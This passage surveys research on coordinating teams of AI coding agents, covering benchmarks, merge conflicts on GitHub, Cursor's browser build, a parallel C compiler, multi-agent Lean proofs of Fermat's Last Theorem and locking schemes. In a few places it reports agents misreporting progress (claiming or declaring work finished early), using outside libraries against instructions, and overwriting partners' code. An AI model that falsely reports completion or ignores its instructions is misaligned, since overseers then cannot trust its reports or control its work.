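Small follow-up runs in June suggest that the hardest cases remain hard. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) covers 14 tasks with closely connected features. A single agent solved five, two agents taking turns also solved five, and agents working at the same time solved two. When agents taking turns failed, it was usually because the second broke the first one's feature. Having the first agent leave a small test that the second had to keep passing raised the number solved from five to eight. But the researchers designed this remedy after studying failures on the same tasks, and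 on another 14 tasks without such failures, it lowered the number solved from nine to eight.

### Agents with separate instructions

In CooperBench, the agents know they have a partner. But on a large codebase, two people may each send an agent to work without knowing about the other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 155 tasks. In "contradictory" tasks, the obvious solutions clash, but a joint solution exists. For example, one person wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, another wants it in descending order, and both agents rewrite the same line. In "complementary" tasks, the agents change different parts that have to fit together.

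The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks:

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| The same, but each also gets the other's full request | 56% | 83% |
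| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% |

Six combinations of coding tools and open-weight models (which anyone can download) showed the same pattern. Their average fell from 60% to 19% on contradictory tasks and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones. So the gap has narrowed on CooperBench but remains wide on tasks that researchers choose because they are hard to combine. Developers have since released stronger models, which these results don't cover.

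In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no combination of the two passed both sets of tests. Nearly all of these cases produced a merge conflict. On complementary tasks, the code more often merged cleanly and then broke because the agents had chosen different names or data formats. These later failures are semantic conflicts like the one in the shop program.

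Mediratta and colleagues also found better conversations than Khatua and colleagues had. Of the conversations on contradictory tasks, 88% dealt with the code that both agents needed to change, and 59% reached a concrete agreement. But the agents never read about a third of their messages, and read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit. They had to check for messages themselves, so automatic delivery might help. It would probably not be enough, since CooperBench's agents received every message immediately and gained nothing.

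Sharing the full requests helped much more. Agents that had them usually decided who would own the disputed code, and runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. In 15% of these conversations, one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew. That works for two agents but would defeat the purpose of having 100.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) tested how much one accurate message helps. The researchers changed functions in Django, a framework for building websites, for example by renaming them, while an agent wrote code that used the old versions. In 105 of 108 runs, the two changes merged without a conflict but then failed a test that each had passed alone. When the agent got an accurate description of the finished change beforehand, the merged code worked in 89 of 108 runs. In practice, agents rarely have such a description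 because their partner's work isn't finished.

These high failure rates come from tasks designed to cause failures. Xia and colleagues also had agents redo 417 pairs of real changes to Django, and only one of 834 runs showed this kind of interference. That rate is probably lower than in everyday work, because the researchers used only pairs that merged cleanly, and Django's reviewers had already accepted the original changes. The true rate lies between the two, and measuring it would require records of agents' work from before anyone reviewed it.

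### Conflicts on GitHub

Two studies looked at what agents have submitted to real projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Contributors there usually submit a pull request, a proposed change that the project can merge or reject.

*AGENTICFLICT* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) replayed the merges of 107,026 pull requests by five coding agents and found that 27.7% conflicted with the project's main code. The sample came from a collection of 932,791 pull requests, of which 142,652 were kept because they were still open or had been closed without merging, but not all of those merges could be replayed. The conflict rate rose from about 10% for pull requests that changed around two lines to nearly 30% at 25 lines. It also ranged from 15% for GitHub's Copilot to 32% for Codex, but that comparison does not adjust for size or project, so it is weak evidence that Codex is worse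 at avoiding conflicts.

This study provides little evidence about conflicts between agents, since people may have written the code that the pull requests conflicted with. A pull request can also become outdated because nobody deals with it for weeks. Leaving out merged pull requests probably raises the conflict rate, because changes that don't conflict are easier to merge.

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, compared agents' pull requests with each other. Their data cover 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 projects between December 2024 and July 2025. About 79% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same project. To keep a few very busy projects from dominating the result, the researchers drew one such pair from each of 747 projects and tried to merge the two changes. They could evaluate 716 pairs:

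| Pair | Conflicts | Rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent product | 119 of 601 | 19.8% (16.8% to 23.2%) |
| Different products | 48 of 115 | 41.7% (33.1% to 50.9%) |

The difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that agents from different companies work together less well. The two groups come from different projects, and some developers may have given the same task to two products to compare them. Mixed pairs were also rare, at 0.5% of all pairs open at the same time.

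About 42% of the reported conflicts were over whole files. Either one agent had deleted a file that the other had changed, or both had created a file with the same name but different contents.

Xu and colleagues call their rates a conservative lower bound because replaying a merge, without building the program or running tests, detects textual conflicts but misses every semantic one. That is a fair point about conflicts of all kinds, but the replay can also inflate the rates. A project may never have intended to merge both pull requests. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) also describes how two pull requests can conflict even when their own changes do not overlap. Suppose one agent starts a branch in March and edits a function. In April a human rewrites that function in the main code, and in May a second agent starts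 a branch from there and edits something else. Merging the two branches produces a conflict over the function, which the second agent never touched.

Pull requests also show only the end of the process. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) argues for recording how agents claim and divide tasks, since they may conflict over tasks long before they submit any work.

Conflict rates for agents can't yet be compared fairly with those for human projects. Ogenrwot and Businge cite a study of 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work, and Shen and colleagues found textual conflicts in about 14%. Those figures are similar to the rate for pairs from one product, but they cover merges that developers carried out, while the agent studies count pull requests that no one merged, or pairs that perhaps no one would have merged. Ogenrwot and Businge plan to collect human pull requests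 from the same projects, which would make the comparison much fairer. For now, the human pairs in CooperBench are better evidence that people coordinate more successfully than agents, though they worked on small tasks made for the benchmark.

### Have agents fought edit wars?

No study seems to have recorded AI agents in a lasting revert loop like the one between Mathbot and FrescoBot. Most experiments could not have produced one, because each agent submits its changes once and stops.

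The closest case is a test by Mediratta and colleagues in which two agents took four alternating turns on the same code. In 15% of runs, an agent restored work that had disappeared in between. This rose to 39% when the agents could also see the edit history. With the history, agents also overwrote their partner's work more often, after 30% of turns instead of 15%.

This is surprising because a visible history is supposed to help contributors understand each other. From the transcripts, it seems that agents compared their partner's edits with their own instructions, judged them failed attempts, and replaced them. Without the history, agents sometimes assumed the same code was part of the existing program and built on it. The history showed the partner's changes but not the request that would have explained them. Adding the reason to each entry might reduce the overwriting, but the researchers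 did not test this.

Four turns are too few to tell whether the agents would have stopped, and a short experiment could easily miss a loop as slow as the one between Mathbot and FrescoBot.

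## Who should divide the work among AI agents?

Linux developers mostly choose their own tasks, and maintainers decide which results to accept. In companies, managers more often divide and assign the work. In some teams of AI agents, every agent picks its own task, while in others a planner divides the work among worker agents. CooperBench's pair with a lead agent did slightly better than a single agent, but a pair hardly needs a manager. In 2026, several companies tried these arrangements with teams of ten to 1,000 agents.

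### Cursor's web browser

Early in the year, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had agents build a web browser from scratch. A single agent had soon lost track of the plan and kept saying it had finished.

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a first team at Cursor in which all agents had the same role. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, then locked the file while claiming a task so that no two agents could claim the same one. Agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and refused a write only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more robust, but agents still avoided hard tasks. They made small, safe changes, and none took on a large part of the browser.

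Cursor went through three more designs, which Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, sets out in detail:

| Design | Who divided the work | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, executor, workers and judge | The planner wrote a full plan, the executor gave out the tasks, and the judge decided whether to run another round | Each round waited for the slowest worker, and the plan could not change during a round |
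| One continuous executor | The executor planned, gave out tasks, reviewed code and merged it | It had too many jobs. It paused at random, did workers' tasks itself and declared the project finished too early |
| Planners within planners | A root planner, which could hand parts of the project to subplanners | Cursor kept this design |

The final design works like this:

1. The root planner studies the code and writes specific tasks. It writes no code itself.
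2. If one area is too large, the planner creates a subplanner that takes over that area and can create subplanners of its own.
3. A worker picks up one task and completes it in its own copy of the code, without talking to other workers.
4. The worker writes a handoff, a report on what it did, what it found and what worries it. The system sends this to the planner that requested the task.
5. The planner fetches the latest code and writes new tasks.

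The handoff gives the planner information it could not have had when it wrote the task. Workers never communicate directly, so when one discovers something that affects another, the other learns of it only if a planner passes it on.

Cursor also tried sending every change through an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts. Hundreds of workers ended up waiting for it, and they could already resolve conflicts themselves, so Cursor removed it. Linux avoids this bottleneck because maintainers review most changes before they reach Torvalds.

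At its peak, the team made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. It wrote more than a million lines of code across 1,000 files in about a week.

These figures measure activity, not the quality of the browser. Lin calls the result almost entirely runnable and says errors stayed few and steady, but gives no error rate. The agents also used some outside libraries, although they were told to build the browser from scratch. The first version's design could not have grown into a full browser, and Lin blames the original instructions for this.

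It is also hard to tell how much the hierarchy helped. Cursor changed the models and the prompts along with the structure, and Lin thinks the prompts mattered more than the models or the software around them. The flat team could therefore have done better with later prompts. A July follow-up, *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026), compared an older and a newer Cursor team that each built the database program SQLite from scratch. In that test, better coordination mainly saved money, giving similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

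In a later run, the agents split the browser's code into many self-contained modules, a change that did not involve managers. The code was badly broken for a few days, but afterwards the team worked several times faster. Much of the gain came from faster compiling. Hundreds of agents had been compiling one large program on the same machine, and now they spent far less time waiting for code to compile.

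### A C compiler with no manager

In February, Carlini, a researcher at Claude's developer, Anthropic, ran a team of 16 agents with no planner. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes their job, which was to write a compiler for the programming language C that could compile the Linux kernel.

Each of Carlini's agents chose its own task and claimed it by adding a small text file, named after the task, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. Cursor's system had a similar number of agents (20) and also used locks, but its agents got stuck. They all had to lock the same file, whereas a claim in Carlini's folder blocked only one task. This is probably why Carlini's agents spent much less time waiting.

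At first the work was easy to divide, because Carlini had collected large sets of compiler tests and each failing test was a separate task. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program.

Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel and got stuck. The kernel either compiled and worked or it didn't, so every agent ran into the same first bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, which made sixteen agents no faster than one. A manager would not have helped much, because nobody could see which other parts of the compiler were faulty until someone had fixed the first bug.

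Carlini's solution relied on GCC, an established compiler that was known to compile the kernel correctly. Suppose the kernel has 1,000 files, exactly one of the first 100 exposes a bug, and one agent is checking those 100:

1. The agent compiles files 1 to 100 with the new compiler and the other 900 with GCC. The kernel crashes, so the new compiler must have mishandled one of the 100.
2. It compiles only files 1 to 50 with the new compiler. The kernel works, so the problem is in files 51 to 100.
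3. It keeps halving the group. After about seven halvings one file is left, and the agent can look for the bug there.

Meanwhile, other agents do the same with other files and find different bugs. (Carlini's program picked the files at random, and the numbers here are invented.) Later the team also had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together, a problem that resembles a semantic conflict.

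In two weeks, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. It can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, although on one of them it relies on GCC for an early stage of start-up. The programs it produces run slower than those GCC produces with all optimisations off. By the end, new features and fixes often broke something that had worked, even after Carlini introduced stricter automatic tests.

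No agent managed the team, but Carlini did some of a manager's work. He wrote or collected the tests, noticed when the agents were stuck and built the tool that got them moving again. He also gave some agents permanent jobs, such as removing duplicate code, writing documentation and criticising the design. So the experiment shows that agents can choose their own tasks when a person has already arranged the work into useful ones.

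### Up to 80 agents and one game

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to create a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own computer and access to a shared forum and code repository. The researchers compared five models and three prompts. The first prompt told the agents only to form teams and work together. The second listed the kinds of team to form, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers. The third named one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

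| What varied | What changed |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Very little |
| Team size | A smaller share of proposed changes got merged in larger teams, with a steep fall for the two oldest models |
| Model | The older models left most changes unmerged. The newer ones merged most of them, but differed in how much code they shared |

In teams of 80, the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

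The researchers measured how closely agents worked together by calculating how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents, giving more weight to files the agent had mostly written itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 50% of another would score (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.24. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a relatively high degree of sharing.

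Anthropic treats the low scores as a sign that agents were hardly working together. That may be right, but a well-designed modular program would also produce low scores, because each part would need only one author. Distinguishing the two cases would require comparing the scores with how well the parts fit together.

The experiment is some evidence that putting an agent in charge doesn't help much by itself. But every game was bad, so the experiment could not have shown that one structure produces better games than another. The games ran too fast for people, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. The chief executive may also have had less information than Cursor's planners, which received a report from every worker.

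Anthropic's other experiments suggest that agents often pick the same thing when they choose freely. In an early version of the game project, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a team to build something impressive, with each agent making its own project, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Benkler argued for self-selection on the grounds that people differ and know their own strengths, but copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice. They therefore need at least a way to see which tasks are already taken.

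Flat teams did better when the tasks were independent. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, discuss them on a forum and review each other's findings. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The comparison is uneven because the team used about four times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and could search more of the code. In the code that both groups searched, the cost per flaw was similar. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so each method found flaws that the other missed.

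### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic released a formal proof written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A team of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days.

The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform for writing formal proofs. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, describe how it breaks a hard theorem into small tasks that different agents can take on. A simple theorem shows the idea:

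| Statement | Depends on |
|---|---|
| T: n × (n + 1) is even for every whole number n | A and B |
| A: of any two consecutive whole numbers, one is even | nothing else |
| B: a whole number times an even number is even | nothing else |

One agent proves T on the assumption that A and B are true, and Lean checks that T follows from them. Two other agents prove A and B at the same time. They don't need to read each other's proofs or the proof of T, because the proofs share only the exact wording of the statements. When Lean has accepted all three proofs, the platform marks T as proved. If A is too hard, whoever is working on it can split it further.

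These links form a graph in which each statement points to those it depends on. An agent can query the graph for unproved statements that are ready to work on, so it does not need a manager or a complete picture of the project. Each statement and each proof also has its own file, so agents rarely have to edit the same file.

This only works if the statements are true. If someone had written "both are even" in A, no one could prove it, and the proof of T would be useless. Agents therefore usually checked each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Anthropic's timeline of the run, describes a false lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a larger one) that got past one reviewer on the last day. Another agent found a counterexample before anyone had relied on the lemma.

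Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found that only about 43% of formally proved statements were faithful to the intended claim. People on Prove2Me therefore review a project's goal, main definitions and milestones, and agents add the other statements freely. For Fermat's theorem, a program confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

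The only mathematics people wrote in this run was the one-line statement of the goal, though they sometimes suggested what to do next. The agents could build on existing libraries, and they adapted 106 files from two earlier projects. They proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof did not use about 800 of these, or less than 3%, although this does not count failed attempts.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a five-year project to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code and confirmed that it checks out. In a post on his blog, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reports that the code has more than 13.4 million lines and takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, so it is awkward for others to use. Anthropic acknowledges that most of it is not in a form that Mathlib would accept.

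In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported a second proof by a much larger team with a simple hierarchy. One lead split up the problem and gave the parts to 999 helpers. They used an ordinary database instead of Prove2Me to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work.

| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Dozens of agents | One lead and 999 helpers |
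| Shared record | Prove2Me's graph | General-purpose database |
| Supplied for this proof | The final statement | 60 statements including the final one, the definitions they use, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 proved lemmas |
| Direction during the run | Occasional suggestions from people | 19 automatic reminders to the lead |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About a third as many |
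| Length | 13 million lines | About a seventh as long |

The second proof is a large improvement, but it does not show that a lead is better than a graph, because the second team also had a newer model and less work to do. The 59 intermediate statements gave it a division of the proof that the first team had to work out, and the 47 lemmas came from the first proof. The November run does show that a team of 1,000 can finish such a project with general tools and very little prescribed organisation, once someone has set the milestones.

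Going by the figures in the table, the 1,000 agents together wrote only about three times as many tokens per hour as the dozens of agents had. Many of the 1,000 probably spent much of their time waiting for tasks or for Lean to check their proofs.

### Plans that became a blackboard

Agents can also see what others are doing without a database or graph. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes a practice project at the consulting firm Thoughtworks, where ten engineers directed many agents that built a system for airlines to use when flights are disrupted. They worked from one specification with numbered sections and finished in four days.

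The engineers had told the agents to write plans for each section, keep them in the code repository and update them. To catch broken builds early, the agents also had to merge their work into the main code constantly. As a side effect, every agent kept receiving the others' plans. One agent was writing a component that searched for ways to get flights moving again, and another was writing the component that would check whether a proposed solution broke any rules. The first agent could see from the plans when the second agent's component was ready to connect. Agents began to mark lines of a plan as in progress, and others left those lines alone.

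Edwards-Alexander recognised this as a blackboard system, a design that dates back to a speech-recognition program called Hearsay-II. Programs in a blackboard system each read a shared memory and add whatever partial solution they can for others to use, instead of sending each other messages. The design deliberately uses stigmergy, and here the plans are the traces.

This ended because the constant updates overloaded the automatic builds and tests. The engineers told the agents to submit larger, finished pieces of work, so the agents stopped getting regular news of each other's progress. Edwards-Alexander recommends a channel separate from the code, which the November Fermat team had in its database. He doubts that he could reliably get agents to share their plans this way again. The evidence is one person's account of four days, without a comparison group, but it explains why a shared record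 is useful. The agents could see from the plans what each of them intended to do next, which a record of finished changes cannot show.

### Team structures on equal budgets

All these projects changed several things at once. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled comparison of a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. Single agents and teams had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. In an independent team, agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a decentralised team, all the agents discuss the task in rounds. In a centralised team, one agent assigns subtasks and combines the results. A hybrid team adds some direct discussion between agents to the centralised design.

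The table gives each team's average result relative to a single agent's:

| Task | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Making items in the game Minecraft | −70% | −42% | −50% |

The centralised team was best at financial analysis, where agents can study different sources at the same time. The steps of a Minecraft task, however, have to happen in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. In the centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked materials that every agent could already see, and only the third agent's work was necessary.

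The decentralised team did better than the centralised one on three of these four tasks, so the study gives little support to the idea that agents generally need a manager. Every kind of team did 2% to 15% worse than a single agent on a test of real software faults, although the test included only 20 faults.

The paper also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed, which the paper measured more directly, was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for a single agent.

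The study is limited as evidence about building a browser or writing a long proof, because a single agent could attempt every task and teams had to share one agent's budget. Cursor used a team because it wanted to spend ten times as much and get ten times as much done. If extra money is available, what matters is how much faster a team can finish the work.

Part of the answer is a standard result from computing called Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work can be divided equally among n workers, and the rest must happen in sequence, the most they can gain is

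speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of the work can be divided, 16 agents are at most 6.4 times as fast as one, and 1,000 agents are at most 9.9 times as fast. If 99% can be divided, the limit for 1,000 agents rises to about 91 times. Carlini increased the share that could be divided when he used GCC to split up the kernel. *Language model teams as distributed systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of language models follow classical laws of this type, with limits that depend on the structure of the task, and that centralised and decentralised teams have different weaknesses.

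Amdahl's law doesn't account for the way one agent's discovery can help the others. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave agents no roles, only a shared directory where they could leave files for each other. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games, a team with a shared directory solved as many tasks as a group of independent agents four times its size. Four agents with a shared directory also wrote a 1,957-byte image-recognition program, smaller than the best known human entry of 2,461 bytes. The advantage could disappear when agents had little computing time or no clear measure of progress. The puzzle games and the programming task both had a clear goal, and an agent could copy a good idea without breaking anyone else's work.

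### A small core, or a firm?

Kittur and Kraut found that large groups of Wikipedia editors did better when a few people did most of the work. Linux combines a small group of maintainers with modular code. A similar structure might explain why the successful agent teams worked, with a small core setting the direction and many workers doing modular tasks.

The five large projects fit only part of this explanation:

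| Project | Who defined the pieces | Who chose a worker's task | Could a program check the pieces? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Planners | Planners wrote tasks, workers picked them up | Partly | Mostly runs |
| Compiler | Carlini, through tests | Each agent | Yes | Works, with gaps |
| Game | The agents | The agents or a chief executive | Hardly | Poor |
| Fermat, September | The agents, in the graph | Mostly each agent | Yes | Complete |
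| Fermat, November | People set milestones, the lead did the rest | The lead | Yes | Complete |

All the successful projects had modular tasks and a shared way to find out whether a piece was finished. Their cores varied much more. In the compiler project the core was one person and a set of tests, while in September's proof any agent could add statements to the graph. Agents succeeded both when they chose their own tasks and when a lead assigned them. Five projects with different models and goals cannot prove much, but they suggest that defining the tasks well matters more than who assigns them.

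The alternative view is that a team of agents is a firm. Someone owns it, sets its goal, pays for it and can shut it down. Its workers can't refuse a task or take a copy of the work and leave. Lin observes that Cursor's final design resembles how some software teams operate. Benkler's argument that managers know too little about people's talents is also weaker for agents, because 1,000 copies of one model have no differences in talent for a manager to discover.

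This describes who has authority more accurately than peer production does, but it doesn't mean the work should run through managers. Managers have limited attention even when they are agents, as Cursor found with its overloaded executor and its integrator. A worker deep in a problem may also know better than the planner how to split it. Prove2Me lets the worker split it, while Cursor's workers had to report back and wait for a planner to act. A company can own all the agents and still let them pick tasks from a shared list, just as it can use open-source methods for its own software.

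Prove2Me is open to anyone with an agent, which makes it closer to peer production than the other projects. Anthropic's researchers tried working that way in a small trial. Their agents, run on three personal subscriptions and coordinating only through the platform, formalised Vinogradov's three primes theorem (every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes) in three days. The participants were colleagues, so the trial did not test whether strangers with different aims would cooperate as well.

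Neither explanation works well for projects whose goal is unclear. A browser has published standards, a C compiler has test suites and an established compiler to compare it with, and a theorem has an exact statement, so the teams working on these didn't have to decide what a good result would be. The game teams had to decide this themselves, and neither free choice nor a chief executive was enough. Wikipedia's editors face the same problem whenever they argue about what an article should say, and they have needed sources, policies and long discussions to deal with it.

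## Should agents take turns, or edit at once and repair the clashes?

However a team divides its work, two agents will sometimes need to change the same file. One can wait for the other, or both can edit at once and repair any clash afterwards. Database designers have faced the same choice for decades, and most of the methods developers have tried on agents come from their work.

In the shop's program, the invoice file calls `total()` from the orders file. The function adds up an order in euros. Two agents start work at 10:00. Agent A has to make `total()` return whole cents, to avoid rounding errors, and adapt the code that calls it. Agent B has to add to `total()` a €5 discount on orders above €50, and write a monthly sales report that also calls the function. If all goes well, `total()` returns 5,500 for an order of €60, and the invoice and the report both show €55.

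Two things can easily go wrong. If both agents work from the old orders file and each saves the whole file, the second save wipes out the first agent's change, which programmers call a lost update. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced one in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance. The other error is a semantic conflict. B writes the report for a function that returns euros, so the report shows €5,500. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a similar real case, in which one agent's code returned file permissions as a number while another agent's tests expected text such as "755".

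### Exclusive locks

A lock on a file stops everyone else from changing it until the holder releases it:

1. A locks the orders file at 10:00. B asks for the lock and has to wait.
2. A changes `total()` and the invoice, and releases the lock at 10:10.
3. B takes the lock, reads the new version and adds the discount.

Both changes survive, but the lock covers only the orders file. If B read that file before asking for the lock and wrote the report while waiting, the report still shows €5,500.

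A stricter method, two-phase locking, also requires a lock for reading. Several agents can hold read locks on a file at once, but no agent can change the file while another holds one. Agents keep their locks until they finish. This stops B from relying on an outdated copy, but it can cause a deadlock. If A and B both read the orders file and then both try to change it, each waits for the other's read lock. The system has to undo one agent's work and make that agent start again.

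Another option is to lock the interface between pieces of code instead of the whole file. *Claim Plane* (2026) has agents claim rights over shared interfaces before they write. Hall (2026), in *AI agent collisions*, recommends short leases, or locks that expire, so that an abandoned agent can't block the others. This advice is based on experience, not a test. In the example, a lease on what `total()` returns would have made B wait before writing the report.

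Locks make agents take turns, and there is good evidence that taking turns helps. In the tests by Mediratta and colleagues, two agents succeeded more than three times as often on contradictory tasks when they worked one after the other instead of at the same time, with almost no change in token use. Giving each agent a second turn used about 60% more tokens and did not improve success.

Taking turns doesn't protect finished work, though. On contradictory tasks, the second agent overwrote much of the first agent's code in 23% of hand-offs. When that happened, the first agent's feature worked in 37% of runs, compared with 73% otherwise.

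A lock also leaves no record of what agents have already done. *Before the Pull Request* simulated workers that picked tasks from a shared pool, with these results for 32 workers:

| Coordination | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 2.33 |
| Locks | 64% | 3.84 |
| Locks and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 8.00 |

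The workers were simple programs, not language models, and their tasks were abstract units with no code in them, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much work real agents would waste. The zero was almost inevitable, since a worker that checks the record and holds the lock cannot repeat a task. The 64% is more informative because it shows that a lock stops two workers from doing a task at the same time, but not one after the other. Carlini's compiler team used locks without this problem, probably because its tests served as the record, and once a test passed, nobody needed to work on it.

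### Refusing outdated writes

Under optimistic concurrency control, agents work freely, but the system rejects an agent's write if the file has changed since that agent read it. Cursor switched to this method after its trouble with locks.

1. Both agents read version 1 of the orders file at 10:00. A searches for code that calls `total()` and finds only the invoice.
2. At 10:05, B saves the discount, which creates version 2, and the finished report.
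3. At 10:08, A tries to save. The system refuses, because A worked from version 1, and sends A the current file.
4. A makes the change again on top of the discount and saves version 3.

The discount survives, but the report is wrong again. A's search took place before the report existed, and nothing told A to repeat it.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter version called STORM, which refuses a write if any file the agent has read has since changed. If A had saved first, STORM would have refused B's report, because B had read the old orders file. But in the sequence above, even STORM would miss the problem, because the report is a new file that A never read.

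Two agents can also keep making each other's work outdated. To prevent this, after STORM rejects an agent's write, it reserves the file for that agent for a short time, which is in effect a lock.

Liu and colleagues tested STORM on 16 Python libraries whose code someone had removed and whose tests remained. A manager agent divided the missing code among up to four others. The table shows the average share of tests passed per library:

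| Model | One agent | Team with separate copies, merged later | Team with STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM clearly beat separate copies with all three models, but it beat a single agent only with Claude. It did better when every test counted equally, because large libraries then had more weight. On that measure it beat the single agent with every model (46% against 21% for Claude), though the Claude team cost roughly four times as much. The paper's highest scores, 88.2% with Qwen and 87.6% with Claude, are less meaningful because they count every test that either the single agent or the team passed, even though the two solutions are separate programs.

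It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from refusing writes. A team whose only safeguard was an instruction to keep to assigned files scored 65.4%, so STORM improves on that instruction alone. But STORM's agents also left a comment above each change explaining its purpose, and in the one case the paper traces in detail, the manager avoided the clash by giving two connected files to the same agent.

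Larger teams did better with STORM. Increasing the maximum number of working agents from two to eight raised the average from 71% to 87%. The cost rose from $199 to $429, while the total time stayed at about 13 hours.

### The cost of waiting and retrying

A database transaction usually takes milliseconds, so waiting for one or retrying it hardly matters. But an agent may spend minutes generating text between reading a file and changing it. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes both locks and retries slow.

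Suppose two agents have tasks of ten minutes each, and they clash:

| Method | Both finished after | Total working time |
|---|---|---|
| B waits for A's lock | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| B works, fails the check at the end and starts again | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| B works, then spends a minute repairing what the clash affected | 11 minutes | 21 minutes |

The best choice depends on how often agents clash, because the optimistic method takes only ten minutes and wastes nothing when they don't. Agents make clashes more likely by reading widely. An agent may search a whole codebase before changing one line, and all of it then counts as read. Locking everything it read would block the rest of the team, and checking all of it would reject many edits over changes that don't matter.

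The effort a retry takes also depends on how much the agent has to repeat. STORM rejects a single write and returns the current file, so the agent can keep most of its work.

### Merging every edit

A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) avoids both waiting and refusals. It stores a document in such a way that any order of edits produces the same result:

1. Each agent edits its own copy of the orders file, and the edits travel to the other copies almost immediately.
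2. Every inserted character has a permanent identifier and a place relative to its neighbours. If two agents insert text at the same point, a fixed rule decides whose comes first.
3. Once all the edits have arrived, every copy is identical.

A's conversion to cents and B's discount both survive if they are on different lines. But a CRDT merges characters without checking what the code means, so the report still shows €5,500 unless B notices A's edit. The merged code can even be nonsensical. If both agents had replaced the last line of `total()`, both new lines would remain in the file, and the function would stop at the first without ever running the second.

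In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) tested this approach on six small web programs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. One agent wrote an outline with gaps, and up to five others filled them in. To claim a gap, an agent wrote its name beside it, waited 50 milliseconds for the copies to agree, and started only if its name was still there. Each program had 50 parallel runs and 50 sequential runs, 600 in total.

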